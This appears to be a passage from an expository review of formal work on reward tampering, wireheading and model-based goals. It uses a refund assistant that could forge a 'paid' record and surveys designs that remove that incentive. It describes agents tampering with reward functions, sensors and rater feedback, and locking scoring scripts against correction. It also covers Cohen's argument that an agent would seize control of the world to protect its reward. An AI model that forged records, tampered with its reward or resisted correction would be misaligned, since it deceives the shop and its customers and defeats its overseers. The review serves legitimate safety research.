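The refund assistant's choice can be modelled without a universal computer. Suppose it can either do the task or edit the record. Doing the task has a 0.9 chance of both getting Ana her money and producing a "paid" reading, and a 0.1 chance of doing neither. Editing the record will certainly produce a "paid" reading without paying Ana.

| Action | Chance of a "paid" reading | Chance that Ana has her money |
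|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Edit the record | 1 | 0 |

If an observation-based goal assigns a value of 1 to a "paid" reading, doing the task has an expected value of 0.9 and editing the record has an expected value of 1, so the assistant edits the record. A state-based goal about the record's contents leads to the same choice, because the edit does change the record. If a model-based goal assigns a value of 1 to Ana having her money, doing the task has an expected value of 0.9 and editing the record has an expected value of 0, so the assistant does the task.

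Obstacles can change the first assistant's choice without changing its goal. If file permissions or a supervisor stopped one edit in five, editing would be worth 0.8 and the assistant would do the task instead. But if problems at the bank then reduced the success rate of refunds to 70 percent, it would go back to editing. Editing would still be worth nothing to the model-based assistant, however hard the task became.

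An assistant with the observation-based goal might also try to pay Ana and edit the record only if the payment fails. It then gets a "paid" reading every time, which serves its goal as well as editing straight away. Nine customers in ten would get their money, and the tenth's record would also be marked "paid". The model-based assistant has a reason to leave a failed payment recorded as failed, because it can then try again. If a second attempt also had a 0.9 chance of success, retrying after a failure would raise Ana's overall chance of being paid to 0.99. An assistant that had overwritten the record would not know whether to try again, and might pay her twice.

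These numbers depend on the assistant's model taking the assistant's own actions into account. Given a "paid" reading, the probability that Ana has her money is 1 if the assistant did the task and 0 if it edited the record. A model trained only on the shop's past records, which contained no forged entries, might have learned that a "paid" reading always means the money was paid. With that model, an assistant with a model-based goal would value the edit at 1 and choose it, expecting Ana to be pleased. Causal influence diagrams, a later tool, show such dependencies as arrows between actions, readings and outcomes.

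### Dewey's observation-utility agents

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which does not match human goals. Dewey proposed observation-utility maximizers instead. These agents carry their own utility function *U*, predict the whole history of actions and observations that each plan would lead to, and apply *U* to the prediction. No reward arrives from outside. If the designers aren't sure what *U* should be, they can give the agent several candidates and a rule for assigning them probabilities in the light of what it observes. The agent then maximizes the average

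*Σ P(h) Σ P(U | h) · U(h)*,

where *h* runs over the histories that an action might lead to.

Suppose the assistant considers two candidate goals, a "paid" record and Ana having her money, and assigns the first a probability *p* that doesn't depend on what it does. Doing the task is worth 0.9 under either goal, and editing the record has an expected value of *p*. The assistant will therefore do the task unless it is more than 90 percent sure that the shop cares only about the record.

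Demski and Garrabrant explain the advantage with a box that computes rewards. An agent that wants a high output from the box has a reason to break into it. If the agent instead uses the box to score its plans before acting, the plan of breaking in gets a low score, because the box still applies its ordinary standards. They write that with agents of this second kind, "the problem vanishes".

That is true of tampering with the evaluator, but not of tampering with the sensors. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has its own fixed utility function, but it still uses the delusion box because that function depends only on observations. Dewey's framework allows utility functions that also depend on actions, which could penalize a forged reading, but it doesn't specify which function to use. It also doesn't rule out any behavior, because for any agent one can write a utility function that equals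 1 if every action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

### Hibbard's two steps

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts with the example of his own dogs. He can't see them at the moment, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Their happiness matters to him, and he judges it from his mental model of them. He proposes that artificial agents do the same in two steps.

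The first step is to infer a model. From its history *h* of actions and observations, the agent picks the program *q₀* that maximizes *P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)*, balancing how well a program explains the history against how long it is. In the second step, the agent computes utility on the model's internal states *z*, including states it never observes, and weights each by its probability:

*u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)*

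In the second of Hibbard's two small worked examples, a bit in the environment takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent sees the bit and scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the bit's current value. It can predict the bit on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its long-run average is 0.875. If it used a "delusion box" to overwrite what it sees, it would lose track of the bit and average 0.5. The agent leaves its sensor alone because it needs the information to act well. In the first example, the agent has to match a bit that it never observes, and it avoids the delusion box for the same reason.

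Hibbard points out that this motive has a limit. If the world is deterministic and the agent has already learned it perfectly, further observations add nothing, so the agent no longer has this reason to keep its sensors accurate. The assistant in the refund example usually lacks such perfect knowledge, since a transfer can bounce weeks later and the assistant can still do something about it.

The proposal also requires designers to know something about the environment in advance. They have to write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they can only write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and trust that something in the finished model will match it. In Hibbard's account, designers of a chess agent know the whole environment and can write the goal directly in terms of it, but a model-based goal is impossible if designers know nothing about the environment.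 The physical world lies between these cases, and he thinks designers can usually make valid assumptions about it, for example by describing a person with a name, an address and photographs.

For the refund, the specification might include Ana's name, her order number and some description of having forty euros to spend. It could match two customers called Ana. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard leaves the matching to recognition algorithms but doesn't discuss their details. He also argues from two examples rather than a theorem about a broad class of agents.

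The scheme also fails, more simply, when the agent's model of the world is wrong. A later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

### When the model is replaced

A goal defined in terms of an agent's model can become undefined when the agent learns more and adopts a new model. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in the agent's model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer compute the temperature as its goal defines it.

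De Blanc's solution is to translate the new model's states into the old ones. A function *φ* assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the agent values a new state at the average utility of the old states it maps to. He looks for a *φ*, and a second function in the other direction, that make the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and uses a search program to reduce the total.

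He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. It can detect whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one, and the new middle cell mapped to the two old inner cells with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end, which is the desired result.

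But this goal was the easiest to translate, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, De Blanc's numbers would give a value of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the middle one. That translation is defensible, but nobody could say that it is what the designer meant.

The assistant could face a similar crisis over something as ordinary as a refund. Its first model might contain only "refunded" and "not refunded", and a better one might add credit that the customer can spend only in the same shop. De Blanc's method compares models by what they predict, so if the credit produces the same "succeeded" status and the same later events as a refund, the method will probably assign it the same value. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only if the models have finitely many states and the agent's sensors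 and actions stay the same, and it becomes intractable for large models.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent starts with a goal defined on its own old model, but when people give an agent a goal, it is defined on their model. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, named this difficulty the pointers problem. People's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, such as whether someone is happy, and these variables may not correspond to anything in the agent's model. *The pointers problem distilled*, a summary by another author, asks which functions of which variables "(if any)" in the environment or in another model correspond to these latent variables.

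The summary uses depression as an example. Doctors use the word for a cluster of symptoms because it helps them predict how a person will feel and what might help. An AI that predicted the same symptoms by other means might have no variable for depression, so a goal of reducing depression would have nothing in its model to refer to. A goal can also refer to something that doesn't exist in the world. Someone may light incense for the sake of ghosts, and an agent that wants to help this person but knows there are no ghosts has to decide whether the incense still matters.

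Letting people judge the outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because people judge by their own estimates. An agent that maximizes their approval will therefore aim at worlds that look good to them, including worlds where they can't see the suffering. This is a version of the philosophers' distality problem in which the nearer target is a person's opinion.

"Ana has her money" is mostly much easier to specify as a goal than "Ana is happy". The phrase has the same meaning in millions of documents, and a model that predicts what customers write will probably need some variable for whether they were paid. Still, the shop's owner may count a pending credit as a refund, while Ana may not. Even if the right variable exists, someone must find it and connect the goal to it, and experiments must determine whether researchers can read out what a trained model has learned.

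### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who resembles AIXI and plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. They call the study of agents like Emmy embedded agency, and three of its difficulties directly concern goals.

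Emmy has no clean input channel. Her own actions may have shaped any reading she gets, so she cannot treat it as coming simply from outside. A process on a computer is more like Alexei at this level, since its inputs arrive through system calls. But if the assistant writes a file today and reads it tomorrow, it receives its own output as evidence, even though the channel is well defined. A computer-use agent may also be able to edit the harness's configuration or start more copies of itself.

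Emmy's size makes Hibbard's first step difficult. Bayesian learning starts with a set of possible worlds and rules them out one by one. This works well if the true world is in the set, a condition called realizability. An agent smaller than its world cannot hold even one complete and accurate description of it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, an agent's predictions can still be good, but its estimates of latent variables may be bad. This is a problem for model-based goals, because an assistant could predict every reply from the payment company and still be wrong about whether Ana can spend the money.

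A refunds table is finite, and an assistant with the right permissions can read all of it, so a state-based goal about the table may need no latent variables. The world beyond the table, including Ana and her bank, is far too large to read in full, so the assistant's model has to leave out almost all of it.

The third difficulty is making a "stable pointer to value", which would refer to what people want without giving the agent a reason to change the thing it refers to. Demski and Garrabrant consider several attempts. An agent that wants its reward button pressed will seize the button. An agent whose reward is computed by a box inside it has a reason to attack the box. An observation-utility agent that learns what people want has a reason to leave its evaluator alone, but it might still change the people. If a drug made people want nothing except the drug, such an agent could find it easiest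 to satisfy them by handing it out.

In the shop example, the assistant wouldn't need a drug. If its goal is that Ana be satisfied, it could persuade her that a voucher is better than forty euros. If its goal is that Ana confirm the payment, which is the end-to-end check, it could ask her to confirm now so that her case can move forward. A goal about money in her account is harder to fulfill in these ways, because talking to her doesn't put money there. It is also narrower than what Ana wants if she would have preferred a replacement.

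### Universal agents in 2025

Recent work has tried to put AIXI inside its world. The obstacle, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it, is that AIXI cannot consider an environment containing another agent like itself, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Software agents are often in a comparable position, since the customer or scorer in a test may run on the same language model as the agent.

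Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its actions and inputs as one long sequence and predicts both by the same rules. They test it in one of the simplest possible environments, which returns each action as the next input, so an agent that sends a 1 then reads a 1. A person would notice this pattern within a few steps. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns it, and the probability it gives to the whole echoed history falls towards zero.

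An agent that writes a record and reads it back is in exactly this environment, and a model-based goal depends on the agent knowing that it produced the reading itself. But the result is a worst case, because an adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that rescaling joint AIXI's predictions at each step, so that their probabilities add up to 1, lets it learn any deterministic environment. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

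They are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, an older design. Its hypotheses can include agents like itself because it relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would create a paradox. The agent still needs unlimited computing power.

Blog posts from 2012, including Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, considered replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) makes this idea rigorous and proves that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference to utility. The theorem covers the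 goal "a 'paid' reading arrives within 45 days" but not "a 'paid' reading arrives eventually", because without a deadline, later readings can still decide whether the goal is met, however long the agent has waited.

The paper is mainly about a gap in AIXI's predictions. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. One interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying, in which case designers have to assign a value to a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues. They then value the history by its worst possible continuation, using the Choquet integral from the theory of imprecise probability.

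An example in the paper shows that the agent's choice can depend on how the missing probability is interpreted. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 1 in 2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, which still gives a reward of 1 at every step because the environment has no smaller reward. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk under a supposedly pessimistic rule.

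An assistant faces the same choice when its model makes no prediction about what follows "pending". It can treat the case as over and use the value its designers gave to unfinished refunds, or it can assume the worst and keep working. Even in this general framework, though, utility is a function of actions and observations. A goal about Ana's bank account would need a rule for inferring the state of the account from that history, and the theorems don't supply one.

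### What the theorems assume

All of these agents maximize a utility function that somebody wrote down. A computer-use agent has an instruction, a harness and a trained network, and none of these has to contain a function that the agent maximizes. The theorems therefore describe what a computer-use agent would do if it had a certain goal and pursued it consistently, but they can't show that it has that goal, or any single goal.

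The ideal agents also have computing power that no machine could have. Hibbard comes closest to something practical because he allows approximate methods for learning the model, but his program *q₀* is the best explanation of the history, and no known algorithm finds it. He also proves that an agent will not choose to change its own utility function if the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. For an assistant whose instructions and notes are files on the same disk as its work, that condition holds only if someone has set the permissions correctly.

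Lacking some of these abilities makes real agents safer than the ideal ones. Ring and Orseau assume their agents have explored enough to be nearly certain that the delusion box exists. An assistant that hasn't discovered it can write to the ledger will try to pay Ana under any of the three goals, but it may stop once it learns what its permissions allow.

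## Formal theory: when an agent gains by altering its own reward

The program that computes an agent's reward is stored in a file, it reads other files, and people correct it through their accounts. If the refund assistant's permissions cover any of these files or accounts, it can raise its reward without refunding anyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor counting its score, and warned that an agent might coerce a person whose judgement determines its reward. Later theorists have studied which designs give an agent a reason to do such things, and which remove that reason even if the agent can still do them.

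### Causal influence diagrams

In a causal graph, each node is a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a directed path as a chain of arrows that all point the same way, so A → B → C is a directed path but A ← B → C is not.

Their survey uses the example of a farmer who wants to know how slippery a pavement gets when the sprinkler runs. If the farmer only looks at days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, those days may come mostly from one season, and the season also affects the rain. Turning the sprinkler on deliberately removes the arrow from season to sprinkler. Similarly, finding "paid" in a record is evidence about Ana's money, but writing "paid" there removes the arrow from the payment to the record, so the word is no longer evidence about her money.

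A causal influence diagram adds an agent to the graph. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are everything else. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides. For the refund assistant, let *A* be its action, *M* whether Ana has her money, *Y* the reading and *R* the reward. The intended path to reward is A → M → Y → R. If the assistant can edit the record, the diagram also has an arrow from *A* to *Y*, which creates the shorter path A → Y → R.

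In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. It can have such a goal about a node only if the node lies on a directed path from one of its actions to a reward. If every path from the node to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, its only reason to influence the node is to make it more informative. An assistant that uses a bank statement only to decide what to do next might ask for a clearer statement, but would gain nothing by forging one.

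An arrow means that one thing can affect another, though it may not. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. Ruling one out also depends on people having drawn every arrow, and they could miss one if everyone has forgotten about a write permission.

### Kinds of reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the agent to do the task people want, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The observed reward comes from a reward function, a program that turns information about the state of the world into a number. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on this function, on its inputs, or on the feedback that people use to correct it. They treat tampering with feedback as a form of tampering with the function, although computers usually protect the feedback and the function with different permissions.

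| What the agent alters | Example from the 2021 paper | On the shop's computer |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | An agent uses a bug in Super Mario to run its own code and set the score | The scorer's script, the file with its settings, or the running scorer process |
| The function's inputs | A self-driving car uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived | A row in the refunds table, a saved API reply, or the command the scorer uses to read them |
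| The feedback that corrects the function | An agent designs its own update to replace its reward function with one that always gives the maximum | The file of raters' verdicts, the update service, or a supervisor's account |

An agent can also increase its reward by influencing its supervisor. For example, an assistant can get a good rating by sending a misleading summary, without logging in as anyone else.

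An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering. Suppose the assistant gives Ana store credit because the status changes to "succeeded" sooner. It hasn't altered the script, the records or the raters, but the script rewards the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction and argues that designers can address gaming by specifying the reward better, but that to prevent wireheading they need an architecture in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal.

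Whether an action counts as input tampering depends on what people wanted. Suppose an assistant writes a row in a shop's refunds table without paying Ana. This is input tampering if the shop wanted Ana to be paid, but if the shop only wanted the row, the assistant has done its job.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's main example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

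*R = Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)*

Each parameter Θ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent starts with these reversed. If it steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both. Each parameter also has its own tile, and the agent flips the parameter's sign by stepping on it.

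Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. Once the pieces are in place, the rewards at each step are as follows.

| What the agent does | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Flips the diamond parameter and brings everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

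The return is the sum of the rewards. Over ten such steps, the agent that does the intended task has a return of 10. The agent that flips the parameter observes a return of 30, but its return by the user's standard is −10. The agent that avoids correction and never touches a parameter has an even lower return by the user's standard, −20.

According to Everitt and colleagues, an optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, *S* is the state of the grid and Θ stands for the parameters. The user wants the agent to earn reward by moving diamonds, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The agent has an incentive to tamper because it can also earn reward by changing the parameters, along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

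A blog post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, reports an experiment with a similar grid, where the agent could push around the words that defined its reward. A standard learning agent quickly learned to tamper with its reward. It collected more reward than an agent that judged its plans by the current reward function, but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

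### Judging plans by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, while designing a program that could rewrite any part of its own code. In his design, the program evaluates simulated futures with its current reward function. At step *k*, a standard agent maximizes the sum of *R(Sₜ; Θₜ)* over future steps *t*, whereas Schmidhuber's agent maximizes the sum of *R(Sₜ; Θₖ)*. This removes the arrows from future reward functions to the rewards the agent counts. The agent might still prefer a different Θₖ, but that value is already fixed when it acts. As with Dewey's observation-utility agents, a plan to replace the current reward function would get a low score from that function.

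A longer path remains, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, because changing the reward function changes what the agent does later, which affects how well it scores under its current reward function. An agent that plans for this has a reason to preserve its current reward function and to prevent people from correcting it. In the grid, the agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. An assistant whose scorer mistakenly rewarded closed tickets would have a reason to lock the scoring script against its developers.

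The agent can instead plan as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions, even if that is false. Its planning leaves out the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, so it has no reason to resist correction or to flip the parameters itself, and in the grid it gathers diamonds. But it may waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and removing them after a correction. It also has no reason to seek correction or to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the learning algorithm may affect whether an agent plans this way. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for changes to the reward function, while Q-learning, which assumes the best next action, may naturally ignore them.

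Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, as they can when it is a scorer's script in a shared folder, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Both versions also assume that the function scores only the state of the world, not future versions of itself. The version for the agent that plans ahead further assumes that the function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

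### Learning what the user wants

An agent can also treat its reward function as unknown and try to learn it. In direct learning, the reward depends on what the user wants, which the agent can't change, and the user's corrections are only evidence of what that is. Corrections therefore affect reward only through the agent's decisions, so the agent has an incentive to make them informative but not to make them favorable. In the grid, an agent that knows it can trust the user's correction goes to the user as soon as possible.

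The designer has to specify how the user's corrections relate to the true reward, which is difficult. The agent can't learn this from experience because it never observes the true reward. If the designer doesn't allow for forged corrections, the agent may believe them, and other mistakes in the specification may lead it to dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An incentive to seek more information can also cause problems. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user, and a milder version would be an assistant that keeps asking Ana whether she has checked her account.

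Another approach uses the reward function that people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. If the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there, the agent can predict that the user would have asked for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. *Counterfactual control incentives* describes a similar method for social media. The algorithm chooses posts by predicting what users would have clicked on if it hadn't changed their opinions. The opinions it can influence then have no arrow to its reward, so it has no incentive to change them.

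This approach requires the agent to predict events that never happened, and it can make the agent ignore real instructions. Suppose the shop's manager introduces a stricter refund rule because of a mistake the assistant made. Under the safe policy there would have been no mistake and no stricter rule, so the assistant might disregard the new rule.

### Rewards based on beliefs

An agent can also increase its reward by falsifying the reward function's input, without changing the function's code. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to what it sees. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area. The agent's action affects its reward along the path A₁ → C₂ → O₂ → R₂, where *C* is whatever turns the state of the world into an observation *O*.

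*DQN agent in toy control problem* describes an agent that earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole. The run should end after one block, and the reward process uses its own camera, pointed at the bottom row, to check this. The agent can in principle place a block in front of the camera and then push in several more.

If an agent and its reward function share a sensor, the agent has some reason to keep the sensor accurate, because it needs the information. That protection disappears when the reward function has a separate sensor, as is common on a computer. For example, a scorer may read a results file that the assistant never needs for its work.

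Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's proposal by computing the reward from the agent's belief about the state instead of from the observation. This removes the direct arrow from *O* to *R*, although observations still shape the belief. An agent that knows it taped a picture to the lens doesn't believe it is looking at a diamond.

The reward function must then match the way the agent's model represents beliefs. Suppose a model represents 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behavior. An agent that anticipates this may try to prevent people from retraining its model, just as it might protect its reward function. The remedy is again to design the agent to ignore such changes when it plans.

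The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task. If nothing the assistant could read depended on whether Ana had been paid, training it to predict its readings would give it no reason to form a belief about the payment.

In theory, a reward function based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations could also prevent input tampering. In this grid, it would reward the agent only for moving one step up and one step right, then stopping. But anyone who could write that function could program the moves directly.

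### Decoupled approval

Some agents learn from a person's approval of each action instead of a reward for its results. In the simplest version, the agent takes an action and the person rates it. An action that takes control of the rating system can then give itself the highest rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes that the agent ask for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it takes.

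Suppose an honest rater gives working a 1 and tampering a 0, but tampering makes the system return a 10 whichever action the agent asks about. If the agent asks about the action it took, tampering gets 10 and working gets 1. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time gets an average rating of 5.5 when it asks about working, because half the answers are 10 and half are 1. When it asks about tampering, the average is 5. Working still has the higher average, so training makes it more likely. Tampering can still corrupt the feedback, but the tampering action no longer gets credit for the inflated ratings.

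In this example the method works because the corruption does not depend on which action the agent asked about. If tampering installed a filter that gave 10 to tampering and 0 to working, the averages would be 5 for tampering and 0.5 for working. A script that an agent can edit could easily contain such a filter. The method also relies on people to foresee the consequences of an action that the agent may not have taken, because the agent considers only immediate approval. A rater asked about a refund by bank transfer would have to think of the possible typo in the account number.

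The paper compares this method with a more familiar defense, a neural network that detects tampering and penalizes it. That network learns from labelled examples, so examples of the tampering must already be available.

### When some rewards are corrupt

Rewards can be wrong even if the agent hasn't altered them. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward because of sensor errors or software bugs. They show that without further assumptions no agent can tell true rewards from corrupt ones.

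The assistant might observe a reward of 0.5 for a bank refund and 1 for store credit. These could be the true values, or a bug could have inflated the reward for store credit, which is really worth 0. The assistant gets the same data in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both, however long it learns. If it always chooses store credit, it does badly when there is a bug, and if it always chooses bank refunds, it does badly when there isn't.

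Independent sources can solve this problem. If at most *q* sources are wrong about a given reward, *2q + 1* sources are enough, because the majority will be right. With one bad source, the assistant needs three, such as the payment company's reply, the bank's confirmation and Ana's message, provided none is copied from another. But the limit on the number of bad sources is an assumption, and it fails if one administrator's password gives the assistant access to several of them.

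Everitt and colleagues also consider making the agent choose partly at random. Suppose ten actions have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and the highest of those rewards is corrupt. An agent that maximizes observed reward always picks the action with the corrupt reward, but one that chooses randomly among the ten picks it only a tenth of the time. However, the random agent passes up the best action most of the time when no reward is corrupt, and it gets little protection if most of the high rewards are corrupt.

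### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an agent could come to tamper with its reward even if its rewards had been perfectly accurate throughout training. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's past data fit two hypotheses equally well: the distal hypothesis that reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis that reward is the number the camera sees.

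A capable agent could test the two by holding a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, so the agent would reject the distal hypothesis and start trying to control what the camera sees. For the refund assistant, the equivalent test would be to write a high score to the scorer's output file without paying anyone. The argument has six assumptions:

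1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias toward the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain from them.
5. It has enough possible actions that some of them would give it secure control of its reward, and it can find them.
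6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

A simple example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions interact. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step, while writing the score directly earns 1 if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if the distal one is. Trying it for one step therefore reveals which hypothesis is true. An agent that thinks the two equally likely gains by testing if it has more than nine steps left. If it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of one in a hundred, it needs more than 891 steps, and at one in a billion it needs about nine billion.

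Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. But an agent that operates computers already needs a detailed model of files and programs, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

Cohen concludes from the last two assumptions that the agent would try to take over the world to protect its reward. An interviewer objects that the agent could more easily change its own code. Cohen replies that people would notice and shut it down, so it would still have to stop them. Using other agents as guards would not help much if they also wanted reward, because the first agent could offer to maximize theirs.

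The argument is more convincing about tampering than about world takeover. The test needs only the first four assumptions and some way to affect the number. On a badly configured computer, permission to edit one file could be enough. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to less advanced agents, since people would shut them down for doing anything that looked bad, but this assumes that somebody checks the file.

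Each of Cohen's proposed remedies makes one of the assumptions false. One is to have the agent care only about its next few rewards, so that an experiment would take up too much of the time it cares about, but such an agent is less useful for long tasks. Another is to isolate the agent and its operator together until the task ends. This is meant to leave the agent no action that could give it outside control, but the agent can then help the world only through what the operator learns.

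Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proposes an agent that considers several plausible models of the world and values each plan by the lowest reward any of them predicts. If reward depends on the operators' satisfaction in one of these models, tampering has a low value under that model, so the agent doesn't try it even as an experiment. The agent also avoids many harmless new actions, and it needs a human mentor to act for it when all its options look bad.

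### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the idea that training with reward produces an agent that wants reward. In policy-gradient training, a common method, an algorithm adjusts the network in the direction

*E[ Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R(τ) ]*,

where *π(aₜ | sₜ)* is the probability that the network takes action *aₜ* in state *sₜ*, and *R(τ)* is the total reward for the run. The adjustment makes actions from well-rewarded runs more likely. Nothing in it requires the network to represent reward or care about it. If the assistant never edited the scorer during training, it was never rewarded for doing so, and it might have learned to care about refunds instead.

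Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. One of his examples is an agent that would give up eating pizza to get reward. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to "model-free" training, where the agent doesn't plan with an explicit model of the world. The objection therefore has little force against AIXI or the planning agents in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, which by definition search for the most reward.

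Cohen has two replies. The first is that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also argues in a forum comment that agents unable to test hypotheses about what leads to reinforcement would fail at certain tasks. The second reply is that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it tries to. This is plausible for an agent that must work out new goals as it goes, but less so for one that performs a familiar task well out of habit.

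The usual counterexample is human evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet many people use contraception. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and could not prepare people in advance for sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can test an agent in imagined situations.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an experiment that complicates both positions. It used PPO, one of the training methods Turner's essay covers, and a reward signal that agents could fill themselves, up to a capped total. In both tasks tested, the agents relieved their simulated needs and ended the run without solving the task. They tampered with the signal, but a consistent reward maximizer would have solved the task, because doing so was optimal. Turner's account of how training shapes behavior fits this result well, but it gives little reassurance to someone who wants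 the task done. A modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to make the agents solve the task again.

Developers fix the weights of many computer-use agents before deployment, and the agents receive no further reward. They still receive test results, status codes and user messages, and may treat any of these as evidence of what they should be doing. Cohen's argument could then apply to an ordinary test report, even if the agent has no concept of reward.

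## Thought experiments: agents that care only about their own computation

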